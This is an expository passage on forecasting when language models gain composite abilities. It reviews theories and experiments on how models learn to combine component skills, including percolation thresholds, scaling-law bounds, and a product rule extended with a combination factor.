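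A constant chance per step is harder to defend. It makes a single skill's curve steepest at the very start of training, so only composites can have a flat period followed by a jump. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a simple network in which each single skill has its own delayed, S-shaped curve. The strength of a skill is the product of two parameters, $a$ and $b$, in successive layers. Each parameter grows at a rate proportional to the other, so if both start very small, growth is slow at first and then speeds up. If $S$ is the skill's final strength, $u_0$ its starting strength and $f$ a quantity that rises with how often the skill occurs in the data, then

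$$\frac{a(t)\,b(t)}{S} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2Sft}}$$

The skill is half learned at $t = \ln(S/u_0-1)/(2Sf)$. A skill with one-tenth the frequency $f$ therefore takes ten times as long, so the network learns common skills first. In earlier work that Nam and colleagues review, researchers fitted this model to the first skill a small nonlinear network learned and accurately predicted the later ones. The tasks were artificial. Each required the network to tell whether a certain set of binary digits contained an odd number of ones.

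If this is right, a single rare skill can produce a jump without composition. Composition would still affect the timing, because a model can't succeed at a task until it has learned the rarest skill the task requires. But measuring that skill during its flat period would help a forecaster no more than measuring the composite task.

### How many skills can a model combine?

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) start from the loss rather than from how fast a model learns particular skills. They represent language as a skill graph, with skills on one side, short texts on the other, and a line joining each text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. For example, to work out who "they" are in "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader needs to understand pronouns and cause and effect,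 and to know something about demonstrations.

A model's competence on a skill is its success rate at answering questions about texts that need that skill. Competence on a combination of skills is its success rate on texts that need all of them. To connect competence with loss, Arora and Goyal make four main assumptions:

- Each text needs the same number of skills, $k$, which nature picks at random.
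- Multiple-choice questions can reveal what a model has misunderstood, and errors on them closely track the excess loss, which is the part of the loss above the floor.
- The usual scaling law holds, so they don't need to explain how training works.
- The texts in the test come from the same distribution as the training data.

They don't assume that a model's errors are independent. The errors may fall on the texts in any pattern, even one that hits certain skills especially hard. Because each text involves a random set of skills, however, the errors can't pile up on too many skills at once. Suppose the model makes a mistake on a fraction $\theta$ of texts. At least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of skills then have an error rate no higher than $\beta\theta$, provided that

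$$k\theta\, D(\alpha\beta \,\|\, \alpha) > H(\theta)$$

$H(\theta)$ is the entropy of $\theta$, which measures how many different sets of texts could contain the errors. $D$ is the relative entropy, which measures how unlikely it is that so many of those texts' links lead to the same fraction $\alpha$ of the skills. For example, if each text needs eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of about 31% or lower. With sixteen skills per text, this limit falls to about 24%. Arora and Goyal infer that more complex texts should teach skills more effectively if the loss falls equally fast on them.

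Their Corollary 13 is the most important result for forecasting. When the loss above the floor falls to $1/k'$ of its old value, the guarantee for combinations of $k'$ skills is the same as the old guarantee for single skills. The case $k' = 2$ shows why. Suppose texts are joined in pairs, and a pair counts as wrong if the model makes a mistake on either half. If 10% of texts have mistakes, at most 20% of pairs are wrong. If the model's error rate halves to 5%, at most 10% of pairs are wrong, which matches the old figure for single texts. Each pair of texts also contains $k$ random pairs of skills, so the earlier argument applies to pairs of skills as it did to single skills.

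The scaling law then gives the cost. Arora and Goyal use one that DeepMind researchers fitted to their Chinchilla models, with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training data:

$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Raising both $N$ and $D$ tenfold divides the last term by 1.9 and the middle one by 2.2, so the excess loss roughly halves. Each tenfold scale-up therefore doubles the number of skills that a model can combine at equal competence. Compute grows roughly with the product of parameters and data, so each of these steps costs about 100 times as much compute:

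| Parameters and data | Compute | Excess loss | Skills combined at equal competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1 | 1 |
| 10× | 100× | 1/2 | 2 |
| 100× | 10,000× | 1/4 | 4 |
| 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 1/8 | 8 |

Suppose a model is good at single skills after training on $10^{10}$ tokens, roughly the amount used for GPT-2. A model with 1,000 times the parameters, trained on $10^{13}$ tokens, should be about as good at most combinations of eight skills as the smaller model is at single skills. If there are 10,000 skills, there are about $10^{32}$ such combinations (counting different orders separately), so the training data can't have included more than a tiny fraction of them.

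This is a lower bound, and Arora and Goyal stress that actual progress could be faster. If the assumptions hold, a forecaster may say that models should be capable of most eight-skill combinations by a certain scale, but not that they will be incapable of them before it. The theory also describes gradual improvement, for which Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", and their corollary does not imply a jump at any particular point.

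The guarantee covers most combinations of skills but doesn't identify which ones, so a particular dangerous combination of eight skills could be an exception. That combination may also involve specialised texts on which the loss falls at a different rate, and Arora and Goyal acknowledge that they can't predict the rate for separate subject areas.

Applying the corollary to real models also requires knowing the floor. According to the OpenAI figures that KIberblick lists, the loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a newer model. If the floor is 0.61, the excess loss has halved, from 0.30 to 0.15, and the number of skills the newer model can combine has doubled. If the floor is 0.31, the excess has fallen by only a quarter. Arora and Goyal note that nobody can work out the excess loss from text alone, because that requires knowing how predictable human writing is.

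### When separate facts link up

The third theory predicts a real threshold. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words belong together, just as a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. For most of the training, the model wrote sentences freely. In the rest, it unscrambled sentences or wrote a sentence containing certain words. Every training step used new sentences.

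The model produced grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. Around step 1,000 it learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, with accuracy rising from almost zero to nearly perfect. Its accuracy on descriptive properties, such as whether a particular entity can be tall, stayed slightly above 10%, about what it would get by guessing among the ten classes, until roughly step 10,000, then rose to 30 to 35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that remembering the pairs it had seen could have explained an accuracy of only 15 to 20% at that stage, so the model must have inferred some pairs it had never seen. It got better at unscrambling sentences shortly after each of the improvements that began around steps 1,000 and 10,000.

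To explain the late improvement in descriptive properties, we can draw a line between an entity and a property whenever they occur together in training. If the training data includes the statements that a man walks, a lawyer walks and a man is stoic, a path connects "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic", and the model can infer that a lawyer may be stoic. Early in training, the lines form only small, separate clusters. As lines accumulate, the clusters merge, and at a certain density one large cluster forms that connects a substantial share of all the words, which mathematicians call percolation.

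The density at which this happens follows from a short calculation. Let there be $|E|$ entities and $|K|$ properties, with each possible line present with probability $q$. An entity leads to about $q|K|$ properties, and each of those leads to about $q|E|$ further entities. Going from entities to properties and back therefore multiplies the number of entities you can reach by about $q^2|E||K|$. If this number is below 1, the cluster soon runs out of new members. If it is above 1, the cluster keeps growing. The threshold is thus

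$$q_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}}, \qquad \text{lines needed} \approx q_c|E||K| = \sqrt{|E||K|}$$

One class in the experiment had 90 entities and 1,800 properties. About 400 lines would be enough, out of 162,000 possible pairs.

Lubana and colleagues assume that the number of lines grows in proportion to training steps. If so, the number of steps before emergence should be proportional to the square root of the number of properties. They tested languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties, so emergence should come about 1.6 times later in the largest language than in the smallest. When they divided training time by the square root of the number of properties, accuracy on descriptive properties began to rise at about the same point in each language. As they had expected, the timing of grammar and verbs didn't change, because the additional properties had nothing to do with either.

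For unscrambling sentences, the point of emergence scaled with the number of properties to the power 1.5, a delay of about 4.2 times over the range tested. The square-root rule would have predicted the jump at the largest size about 2.6 times too early. With 1,800 entities instead of 900, the exponent was about 2. Lubana and colleagues can't explain either exponent, though they suspect that learning to unscramble interacts with other things the model is learning. The theory was good at predicting when the model would learn a structure but bad at predicting when it would use that structure in a task.

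Even the successful test covers less than a threefold range of properties. For one of the measures, any exponent between 0.5 and 1 looked plausible until a closer comparison favoured 0.5.

The theory also gives no good estimate of the first point of emergence. Each training step used 128 sentences, about a quarter of which described properties, giving about 32 relevant pairs per step. The ten classes together needed about 4,000 lines, so if one occurrence of a pair were enough to establish a line, the transition would have come after about 126 steps instead of 10,000. The model probably needs several occurrences of each pair, but adding that requirement to the theory would also raise the predicted exponent above 0.5. A forecaster would therefore have to observe the transition once and then use the formula to predict how it moves as the number of properties changes. If it came at step 5,000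 with 18,000 properties, the forecast for 36,000 properties would be about step 7,100.

Other theorists have extended the idea from facts to skills. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that an ability appears when enough learned regularities connect to form the part of the network that a task needs. Rydel (2026) found something similar in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* by analysing deep linear networks, which are mathematically simpler than ordinary ones. In Rydel's theory, a single fact that links two bodies of knowledge can suddenly make many new inferences possible, and a composition can fail even when the network has learned the premises.

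Percolation and multiplication can also work together. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), lines join skills that a model can combine, and a task with $m$ skills is within reach if all of them belong to the large cluster. In a random graph where each skill has $c$ lines on average, the share of skills in that cluster, $\gamma$, satisfies

$$\gamma = 1-e^{-c\gamma}$$

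If the large cluster contains a fraction $\gamma$ of skills, the chance that all $m$ skills in a task belong to it is about $\gamma^m$. There is no large cluster when skills have fewer than one line each on average. At 1.5 lines, the cluster contains 58% of skills, but only about 7% of five-skill tasks lie entirely within it. At 3 lines, the figures are 94% and 74%. A composite ability can therefore appear abruptly as the model learns to combine more skills, even while its competence on each separate skill stays the same.

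### The number of combinations

This matters more because a few skills can produce many combinations. A task with $L$ positions and $N$ functions available for each allows $N^L$ combinations of one function per position. If any function can go in any position, there are about $(NL)^L$.

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, tested how many combinations of functions a model can learn to apply from a small sample of them. Their transformer had to apply a sequence of five functions to a string of six symbols. Each function replaced every symbol with another according to a fixed code. If each position in the sequence has its own four functions plus the option of doing nothing, there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. Allowing all 20 functions, or doing nothing, in every position gives $21^5$, just over 4 million.

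After training on 30 to 100 combinations, the model could carry out nearly all 3,125 if it wrote down the result of each step. It succeeded on only some of the 4 million, and did worse the further a combination departed from the usual order. Testing only the combinations in the training data would have missed at least 97% of what the model could do.

But a model that saw only one active function at a time in training didn't learn to combine them. Okawa and colleagues' formula has no term for the ability to combine functions, so a forecaster who applied it here would have wrongly predicted success. Ramesh and colleagues needed to add only about ten combinations in the usual order before the model began to generalise to others of that kind. For combinations in unusual orders, 100 examples gave only limited success. Testing for this ability is especially important because a model can lack it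 completely and then gain it from very little data.

When the model had to give the final result without writing the intermediate steps, it failed on new combinations even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. Ramesh and colleagues explain that without those steps, the network must carry out all the functions in a single pass through its layers. If it has learned to apply $F$ in an early layer and $G$ in a later one, it can do $F$ and then $G$, but the opposite order may require a second copy of $F$ in a layer after $G$. Direct answers did work when one function changed the symbols and the other rearranged them, and training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs was enough. A forecast for a composite ability should therefore specify whether the model may write out its steps.

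### Inputs and disagreements

Each theory requires information that a forecaster may not have:

| Theory | What the forecaster must know | What the forecast gives |
|---|---|---|
| Okawa and colleagues | the skills in the task and the learning rate of each | the chance that the model has them all by a certain step |
| Arora and Goyal | the excess loss now, the loss at which single skills are good, and a scaling law | a scale by which most combinations of a certain size should be at least as good |
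| Lubana and colleagues | the facts or skills that must link up, and one observed transition | how the transition moves as their number grows |

The theories disagree about how much harder a task becomes when it needs more skills. With $p = 0.05$, Okawa and colleagues' formula gives a model an even chance of learning a four-skill task by step 36 and an eight-skill task by step 49, so doubling the number of skills takes about 35% more training. Arora and Goyal calculate that the same doubling takes at most ten times the data and ten times the parameters. Because this is an upper limit, it doesn't strictly contradict the first figure, but it is so much higher that it is little help in dating a jump. In Lubana and colleagues' theory, the threshold depends on the size and connections of the whole network, not on the number of skills in a particular task.

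The three accounts also differ on whether anything sudden happens. Arora and Goyal describe steady improvement. In Okawa and colleagues' formula, the chance of success rises smoothly in every case, and the jump comes either from the model going from lacking some skills to having them all or from the choice of axis. In percolation, what the model can connect actually changes at a threshold, and most distant combinations are impossible before it. Forecasters who extend a smooth curve from small models are relying on one of the first two accounts, and they will miss the threshold if percolation is right.

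The order in which a model learns tasks could help to decide between the three theories. If it learns skills separately, it should usually learn tasks that need two skills first, then those that need five, then twenty. If a large cluster forms, tasks of different lengths should begin to improve at about the same time, with longer ones remaining less reliable for a while. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that composite skills in language models reliably emerge after their components, which fits the first pattern but doesn't exclude the second. Ramesh and colleagues found that the order depended on the training data. Their model learned short combinations before long ones when the data consisted mainly of single functions, but it was better at the long ones first when the data consisted of 25 random combinations, which none of the three theories predicts.

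## Finding the component skills and testing whether models combine them

All of these formulas start from a known list of skills, but for a real language model the forecaster has to draw up the list. The forecaster then has to check two assumptions, that models learn the component skills before the composite task and that a model with every component skill can do the whole task. Decent evidence supports the first assumption. The second is often wrong by a wide margin, so the product of the component skills' success rates needs another term.

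### Drawing up the list

Most tests of language models mix several skills, so a low score doesn't show which one the model lacks. As *What do Language Models Learn and When?* points out, a model that does badly on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, may be weak at arithmetic, planning or reading.

It helps to draw the task as a graph. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second needs the first one's result. The paper's example is building a binary search tree, a branching structure that keeps numbers in order, from 1, 2 and 3. This takes only one skill, insertion, but the model must use it three times, and each insertion starts from the tree that the previous one left. Someone who listed only "insertion" might test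 it on an empty tree and overestimate the success rate on later steps.

For broad collections of tasks, forecasters can also start from the skills that occur together. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, label each instruction in a dataset with the skills it needs and link the skills that appear in the same instruction. They then merge closely linked skills into groups, and those groups into larger ones, to build a tree of skills. They use the tree to generate training examples, but a forecaster could use it to look for skill combinations that are plausible but still rare in the data.

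Neither method guarantees that the labels match anything inside the model. For example, a network may carry out what people call "planning" with several mechanisms that improve at different times. Researchers can check the proposed components by testing whether they appear before the composite skill and whether their success rates help to predict it.

### Do components come first?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports the most thorough test of this in real language models. It uses 53 simple tasks, such as forming a plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks, most of which chain simple ones together. To turn "run" into "RUNNING", for example, a model has to add *-ing* and then capitalise the word. The researchers built the chains, so they knew which simple tasks each one required.

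Researchers tested composite tasks and their component tasks on checkpoints saved during the training of ten open models. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and the checkpoints covered up to a trillion tokens of training. A task counted as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, usually 80%. The composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components in 54 of 76 cases (71%), before only one of them in 19, and before both in 3.

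If a composite and its two components emerged in random order, the composite would come last a third of the time and first a third. The observed counts, 54 last and 3 first out of 76, are clearly better than chance. They slightly overstate the result, though, because the checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart and a tie counts as the expected order. For part of the analysis, the researchers gave tasks that never emerged a date just after the end of training. If they did so here too, a composite that no model learned would have automatically counted as following the expected order.

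All three strong inversions involve picking out a first letter. The sample question for that simple task gives a sentence, "the cat went up the tree", and the correct answer is "t", while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word. Finding the first letter of a single word is probably easier, in which case the researchers tested a harder version of the skill than the composites needed. A forecaster could easily make the same mistake and conclude that a composite ability is further away than it is.

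Different models also learned the tasks in much the same order. The rank correlation between two models' orders (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs and never fell below 0.64, even though the model families had trained on different data. Models learned to copy first, and soon after to perform simple operations on text, find facts in a passage and work out whom a pronoun refers to. They learned multi-step arithmetic late. A forecaster can therefore use the order from a finished model as a rough guide to what a new one will learn next.

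The agreement depends on using fixed thresholds. When the researchers instead marked the point where a model reached 50% or 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can reach 80% of a poor best score early without being good at the task.

But knowing the order in which models learn skills isn't enough to predict when they will learn them, because a small change in training can shift the timing a lot. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, reused 17 tasks from the same suite. They trained four models of 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text, after first training three of them on 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data. The model that started with logical derivations reached an average accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the one trained only on web text.

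The difference did not show up in the loss. The model that started with logic and one that started with artificial bracket languages both finished with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 11.07, but they scored 87.4% and 80.3% on the tasks, respectively. The experiment covered only one small model size, and the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the models reached 80%. Still, the result suggests that a date or loss threshold taken from one model may not hold for another with a different early history.

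### Predicting a composite's learning curve

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* also predicts how accuracy on a composite task changes during training, without testing the model on that task along the way. For each task, the researchers compute a function vector, a list of numbers that summarises the network's internal activity on prompts it answers correctly. Tasks with similar vectors tend to have similar learning curves, so the researchers can predict a composite task's curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors.

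They hold out one composite task, $c$, and estimate its accuracy at training step $t$ from the other tasks:

$$\hat a_c(t) = k_c^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y_t$$

Here $y_t$ lists the accuracies of the other tasks at step $t$, $k_c$ lists how similar each of their vectors is to the held-out task's vector, $K$ holds the similarities among the other tasks, and $\lambda$ stops the formula from fitting noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies, with more weight on similar tasks.

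They did this for 26 composites in nine models. The models' average $R^2$ values ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, and the predictions were off by 11 percentage points on average. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted curve for translating a French word into English and capitalising it was off by less than 2 points.

With only the simple tasks as neighbours, the average error rose to 24 points. $R^2$ fell much less, and in two models it went up, because this $R^2$ is a squared correlation and reflects only the shape of a curve. A prediction that was always 20 points too high would still get a perfect $R^2$. The predictions from the simple tasks therefore had roughly the right shape but the wrong height.

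The researchers call this a composition bottleneck because composites seem to share something that their components lack, as one would expect if combining skills is a separate ability. But part of the effect may be statistical. The formula pulls its estimate towards zero when a task has few close neighbours, and leaving out the other composites probably removes the closest ones.

The method doesn't forecast jumps in capability. Its formula estimates accuracy at step $t$ from the other tasks' scores at the same step, so it can replace a test but can't predict scores at later steps. The function vector also comes from correct answers, so some version of the model must already be able to do the task. The method fills in curves within a range of training that researchers have already observed, and its $R^2$ doesn't measure how accurately it would forecast a larger model's performance.

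### Having the skills is often not enough

The best-known early test of whether models can combine skills is *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which uses 101 language skills, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 fairly uncommon topics. For each prompt, $k$ skills and a topic are chosen at random, and the model has to write a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. One prompt called for two sentences about sewing that included a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". When the researchers tried the task themselves with $k = 4$, they took more than seven minutes on average.

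Most models of the time already failed at combining three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, and nearly 8 billion once the topic is included, so the training data can't have covered them all. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers combined skills and a topic that had never appeared together in its training text. They also found that Falcon-180B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard but did worse on SKILL-MIX, so ordinary test scores were a poor guide to this ability.

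SKILL-MIX shows that models can combine skills in new ways. It is less helpful for checking the product rule, because multiplying the success rates of imperfect skills would also give scores that fall as $k$ rises. A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), fine-tuned models on texts that combined one, two or three skills and then tested them on up to five, including skills left out of the fine-tuning. Even small models learned to combine more skills than their examples had shown, according to *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

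Liu, Xu and colleagues studied whether a model can learn skills from examples in its prompt and combine them. In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words". The prompt contains examples of each operation alone and a few with both, followed by a new pair of words with both symbols. They tested 12 open models on nine such composite tasks.

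More examples of the single operations made most models worse at the composite. When the number of examples for each operation rose from 2 to 30, Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5%. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, apparently because they matched the question to whichever kind of example was most common. More examples of the composite itself helped.

The layout of the examples also mattered. With 30 examples of each operation and two of the composite, the 12 models averaged 64%. Adding the intermediate step to the composite examples raised the average only to 67%, and five of the models got worse. Liu and colleagues then wrote every example in the same three-step layout, with question marks in place of the missing steps, so that each single operation appeared at its place in the chain. This raised the average to 73%. These are older and mostly small models,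 and the best systems of 2026 would presumably find the tasks easy. But the models could already find the opposite of a word and swap two words, so the 9-point gain over 64% came from making it clearer how the operations fit together.

The clearest measurement comes from *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which also trained the component skills. The researchers invented thousands of biographies and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer questions from memorised facts and from facts in the prompt. Other questions required both. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model must recall who the partner is and what the partner does.

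Models trained on a single kind of question scored 94% when the facts were memorised and 99% when they were in the prompt. If the success rates multiplied, a model with both skills should score about 93% on mixed questions, which need both kinds of fact. A model trained on both single skills scored 35% on them. Its training had covered everything the mixed questions needed except moving between memory and the prompt. Question length can't explain the gap, because all three kinds of question had the same mix of two to five steps.

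### Does practising single skills teach a model to combine them?

Short reinforcement learning exercises are much easier to write and check than long ones. But in most experiments so far, practice on single skills hasn't reliably carried over to tasks that combine them. If it had, forecasters could largely ignore models' ability to combine skills.

*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of maths skills without showing them any problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both.

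He and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using copies of a 4-billion-parameter model. One copy was trained on single operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. Another was trained on whole sequences of operations for the same number of steps. The copy trained on sequences got better at them and did about as well as the other copy on single operations. The copy trained on single operations got better at those, but gained little on sequences that repeated one operation and almost nothing on sequences that switched between inserting and deleting.

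The gap was widest on tasks that split into branches and later merged the results. As problems got longer, the model that had practised only the single steps quickly fell to nearly zero on the full task. Someone who looked at the component scores would have predicted success, because all the models were close to perfect on the single steps.

They also explain why a low error rate on single skills guarantees so little. Let $\epsilon$ be the error rate on the single exercises and $T$ the number of steps in the composite. Under their assumptions,

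$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C_T\,\epsilon, \qquad C_T \ge T$$

$C_T$ measures how well the exercises cover the situations that come up in the middle of a composite task. For each situation, we add up how often it occurs across the $T$ steps and divide by how often it occurs in the exercises. $C_T$ is the largest of these ratios. With perfect coverage, $C_T = T$, so an error rate of 1% over ten steps means a failure rate of at most 10%. If one situation, such as inserting into a tree that has just lost a branch, is ten times rarer in the exercises than in the composite, $C_T$ rises to 100 and the limit becomes 100%, which rules out nothing. This is a worst case, and the model may handle the rare situation perfectly well, but we can't tell from the single-skill scores.

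A third comparison used functions that transform a string of letters. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, started from a model that had seen worked examples with three functions in a row, and tested it on new chains of four:

| Reinforcement learning on | Accuracy on new chains of four |
|---|---|
| nothing (starting model) | 4.8% |
| single functions | 14.8% |
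| chains of three | 42.6% |

They then removed 8 of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning. Returning them inside chains largely restored performance on longer chains, but returning them as isolated exercises did not. The same happened with what they call routing, the rule that determines which earlier results go into the next step. The ability to combine skills may consist of several things a model has to learn, some of which it can learn without the others.

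*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports an exception. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six families of programming problems about simulated motion, each with one feature such as gravity or a moving box. The model then solved problems that combined features, which it had almost never managed before. The researchers knew of *OMEGA*'s weaker results, and suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can merge one simulation module with another, while a maths problem that needs two skills may call for a new line of reasoning. That seems plausible, though nobody has tested it by changing only the type of composition. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that a measure of combination ability in code applies to mathematics.

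### Several tasks in one prompt

The product rule also assumes that a skill works as well within a larger task as it does alone. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, using unrelated questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three. They put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions in one prompt and checked each answer separately. No question depended on the answer to another, so any loss of accuracy came from putting them in the same prompt.

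Accuracy fell by more than the separate error rates would predict. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when ten questions shared a prompt. Some small open models lost far more. Accuracy changed little on two sets of questions that need hardly any reasoning, and the models rarely came close to filling the context window.

The likely cause is that models think less about each question when there are several. If $T_i(k)$ is the number of reasoning tokens that question $i$ gets in a prompt with $k$ questions, then approximately

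$$\frac{T_i(k)}{T_i(1)} = k^{m}$$

The median value of $m$ was −0.54, so when ten questions are asked together, each gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Easy questions don't need the lost reasoning, but models began to make mistakes on the questions that needed the longest reasoning.

Small losses of this kind matter when every step of a task must succeed. If ten steps each succeed 97% of the time alone but only 90% of the time together, a forecaster who measured the steps alone would predict a 74% chance of completing the task, when the actual chance is 35%. The size of the loss varies, however, and Opus 5 lost only about 1 point with six questions to a prompt and no selection of questions. The pattern of which questions suffered was much the same across prompt sizes for one model (a correlation of 0.81) but had little in common between models (0.24), so a correction measured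 on one model may not suit the next.

### Adding combination ability to the product

The simplest repair is to multiply the product by one more number:

$$P = \kappa \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The $p_i$ are the success rates of the component skills, and $\kappa$ (kappa) is the model's combination ability, ideally the chance that it chooses the right skills, uses them in the right order and passes each result on correctly. The ordinary product rule is the special case $\kappa = 1$.

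If a model performs each of five skills correctly 90% of the time, the product of the five rates is 59%. If $\kappa$ is 0.05, the model succeeds at the composite task only $0.05 \times 0.59 \approx 3\%$ of the time. Improving the individual skills would hardly help, because even with all five perfect, the model would succeed on just 5% of attempts. If $\kappa$ rose to 0.8 and the skills stayed at 90%, the success rate would be 47%.

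To estimate $\kappa$, divide the observed success rate on a composite task by the product of the component rates. In the experiment with invented biographies, this gives

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{0.35}{0.94 \times 0.99} \approx 0.38$$

(The figure is approximate, because the two component rates come from models that had each practised only one skill.)

A $\hat\kappa$ measured this way reflects more than the model's ability to combine skills. If the model has less room to think about each step in the composite task than when each skill is tested alone, the rates measured alone are too high and $\hat\kappa$ comes out lower. If the skills tend to fail on the same attempts, $\hat\kappa$ comes out higher, reaching up to 1.5 for five skills at 90%. A shortcut that lets the model skip a component also raises it. To make $\hat\kappa$ reflect combination ability more closely, it is better to measure the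 $p_i$ inside the composite wherever possible, for example by giving the model a correct set of earlier results and checking only the next step.

The harder problem is that a forecaster needs $\kappa$ before the composite skill has begun to work. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, the success rate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so in the example above $\hat\kappa$ would be 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.03. With no successes, the estimate can't distinguish a model that never combines the skills from one that occasionally does.

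Shorter composites offer a way round this. Suppose that what matters is the handover from one skill to the next, and that each handover succeeds with probability $h$, independently of the others. A task with $n$ skills in a row has $n-1$ handovers, so $\kappa = h^{\,n-1}$. With every skill fixed at 90%:

| Chance that a handover succeeds | Two-skill task | Five-skill task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | 0.5% |
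| 0.5 | 41% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 39% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 59% |

While the model still almost always fails the five-skill task, the forecaster can measure its success rate on two-skill tasks, divide by 0.81 to get $h$, and see whether $h$ is rising. The forecaster can then use three-skill tasks as a check. If $h$ is 0.7, the model should succeed on about 36% of them, and a much lower rate would mean that longer chains add some further difficulty.

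Some combinations of skills may be harder for models than others, even when they have the same number of steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. During reinforcement learning, the model mastered balanced expressions, such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 4), before deep and lopsided ones. It remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as 8 − (6 ÷ (5 − 2)). Both examples use three operations. The short composites should therefore have the same kinds of links as the long one, and even then $h^{\,n-1}$ is only a first guess.

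### How combination ability can jump

In the table above, the success rate on the five-skill task rises from 0.5% to 39% as $h$ goes from 0.3 to 0.9, although the rate on each component skill stays at 90%.

Training on compositions can cause a rise like this, and a small amount may be enough. The model in the biography experiment improved markedly after training on 50 mixed questions. With 12,800, less than a tenth of those available, it roughly matched a model fine-tuned on the whole set. It had already learned most of what it needed. When Cheng, Yin and colleagues left one of the two single skills out of the earlier training, reinforcement learning on mixed questions was far less effective.

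The gains can also extend to longer compositions than those in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second, used the pairs for reinforcement learning, and then tested the models on chains of three problems. Accuracy was higher than after the same kind of training on separate problems: 69% rather than 40% for a model with 4 billion parameters, 74% rather than 46% at 8 billion, 80% rather than 70% at 14 billion, and 78% rather than 58% at 30 billion. The researchers give two possible explanations, that the models learned to recombine skills or that the joined problems simply rewarded correct intermediate answers more strictly.

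Studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has no prior ability to do so. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model was fine-tuned on two operations in a number system that wraps around like a clock, then used reinforcement learning to practise problems with three to five parts. It improved substantially if the fine-tuning had included some two-part problems, but otherwise didn't improve at all, even though it had the separate skills. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to nest functions it had learned one at a time.

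Kong and colleagues' theory suggests one way to reconcile these results. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model sometimes does already. Let $q$ be the share of attempts in which the model makes a certain useful move, such as a correct handover, and let $\Delta$ be how much more often attempts with that move succeed. The push that training gives towards the move is then proportional to

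$$q(1-q)\,\Delta$$

At $q=0$ there is no push, and at 0.1% it is about 250 times weaker than at 50%. A model that almost never combines the skills will therefore make little visible progress for a long time, then improve quickly once successful attempts become common enough to learn from. A few worked examples of composition can take it past most of this slow period. The model in the biography experiment already answered 24 to 35% of mixed questions before reinforcement learning, so it had plenty of successes to learn from, while the model in *Select and Improve* may have had almost none. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports a curve of the expected shape on its six single skills, with the share of problems fully solved in training rising sharply near step 200.

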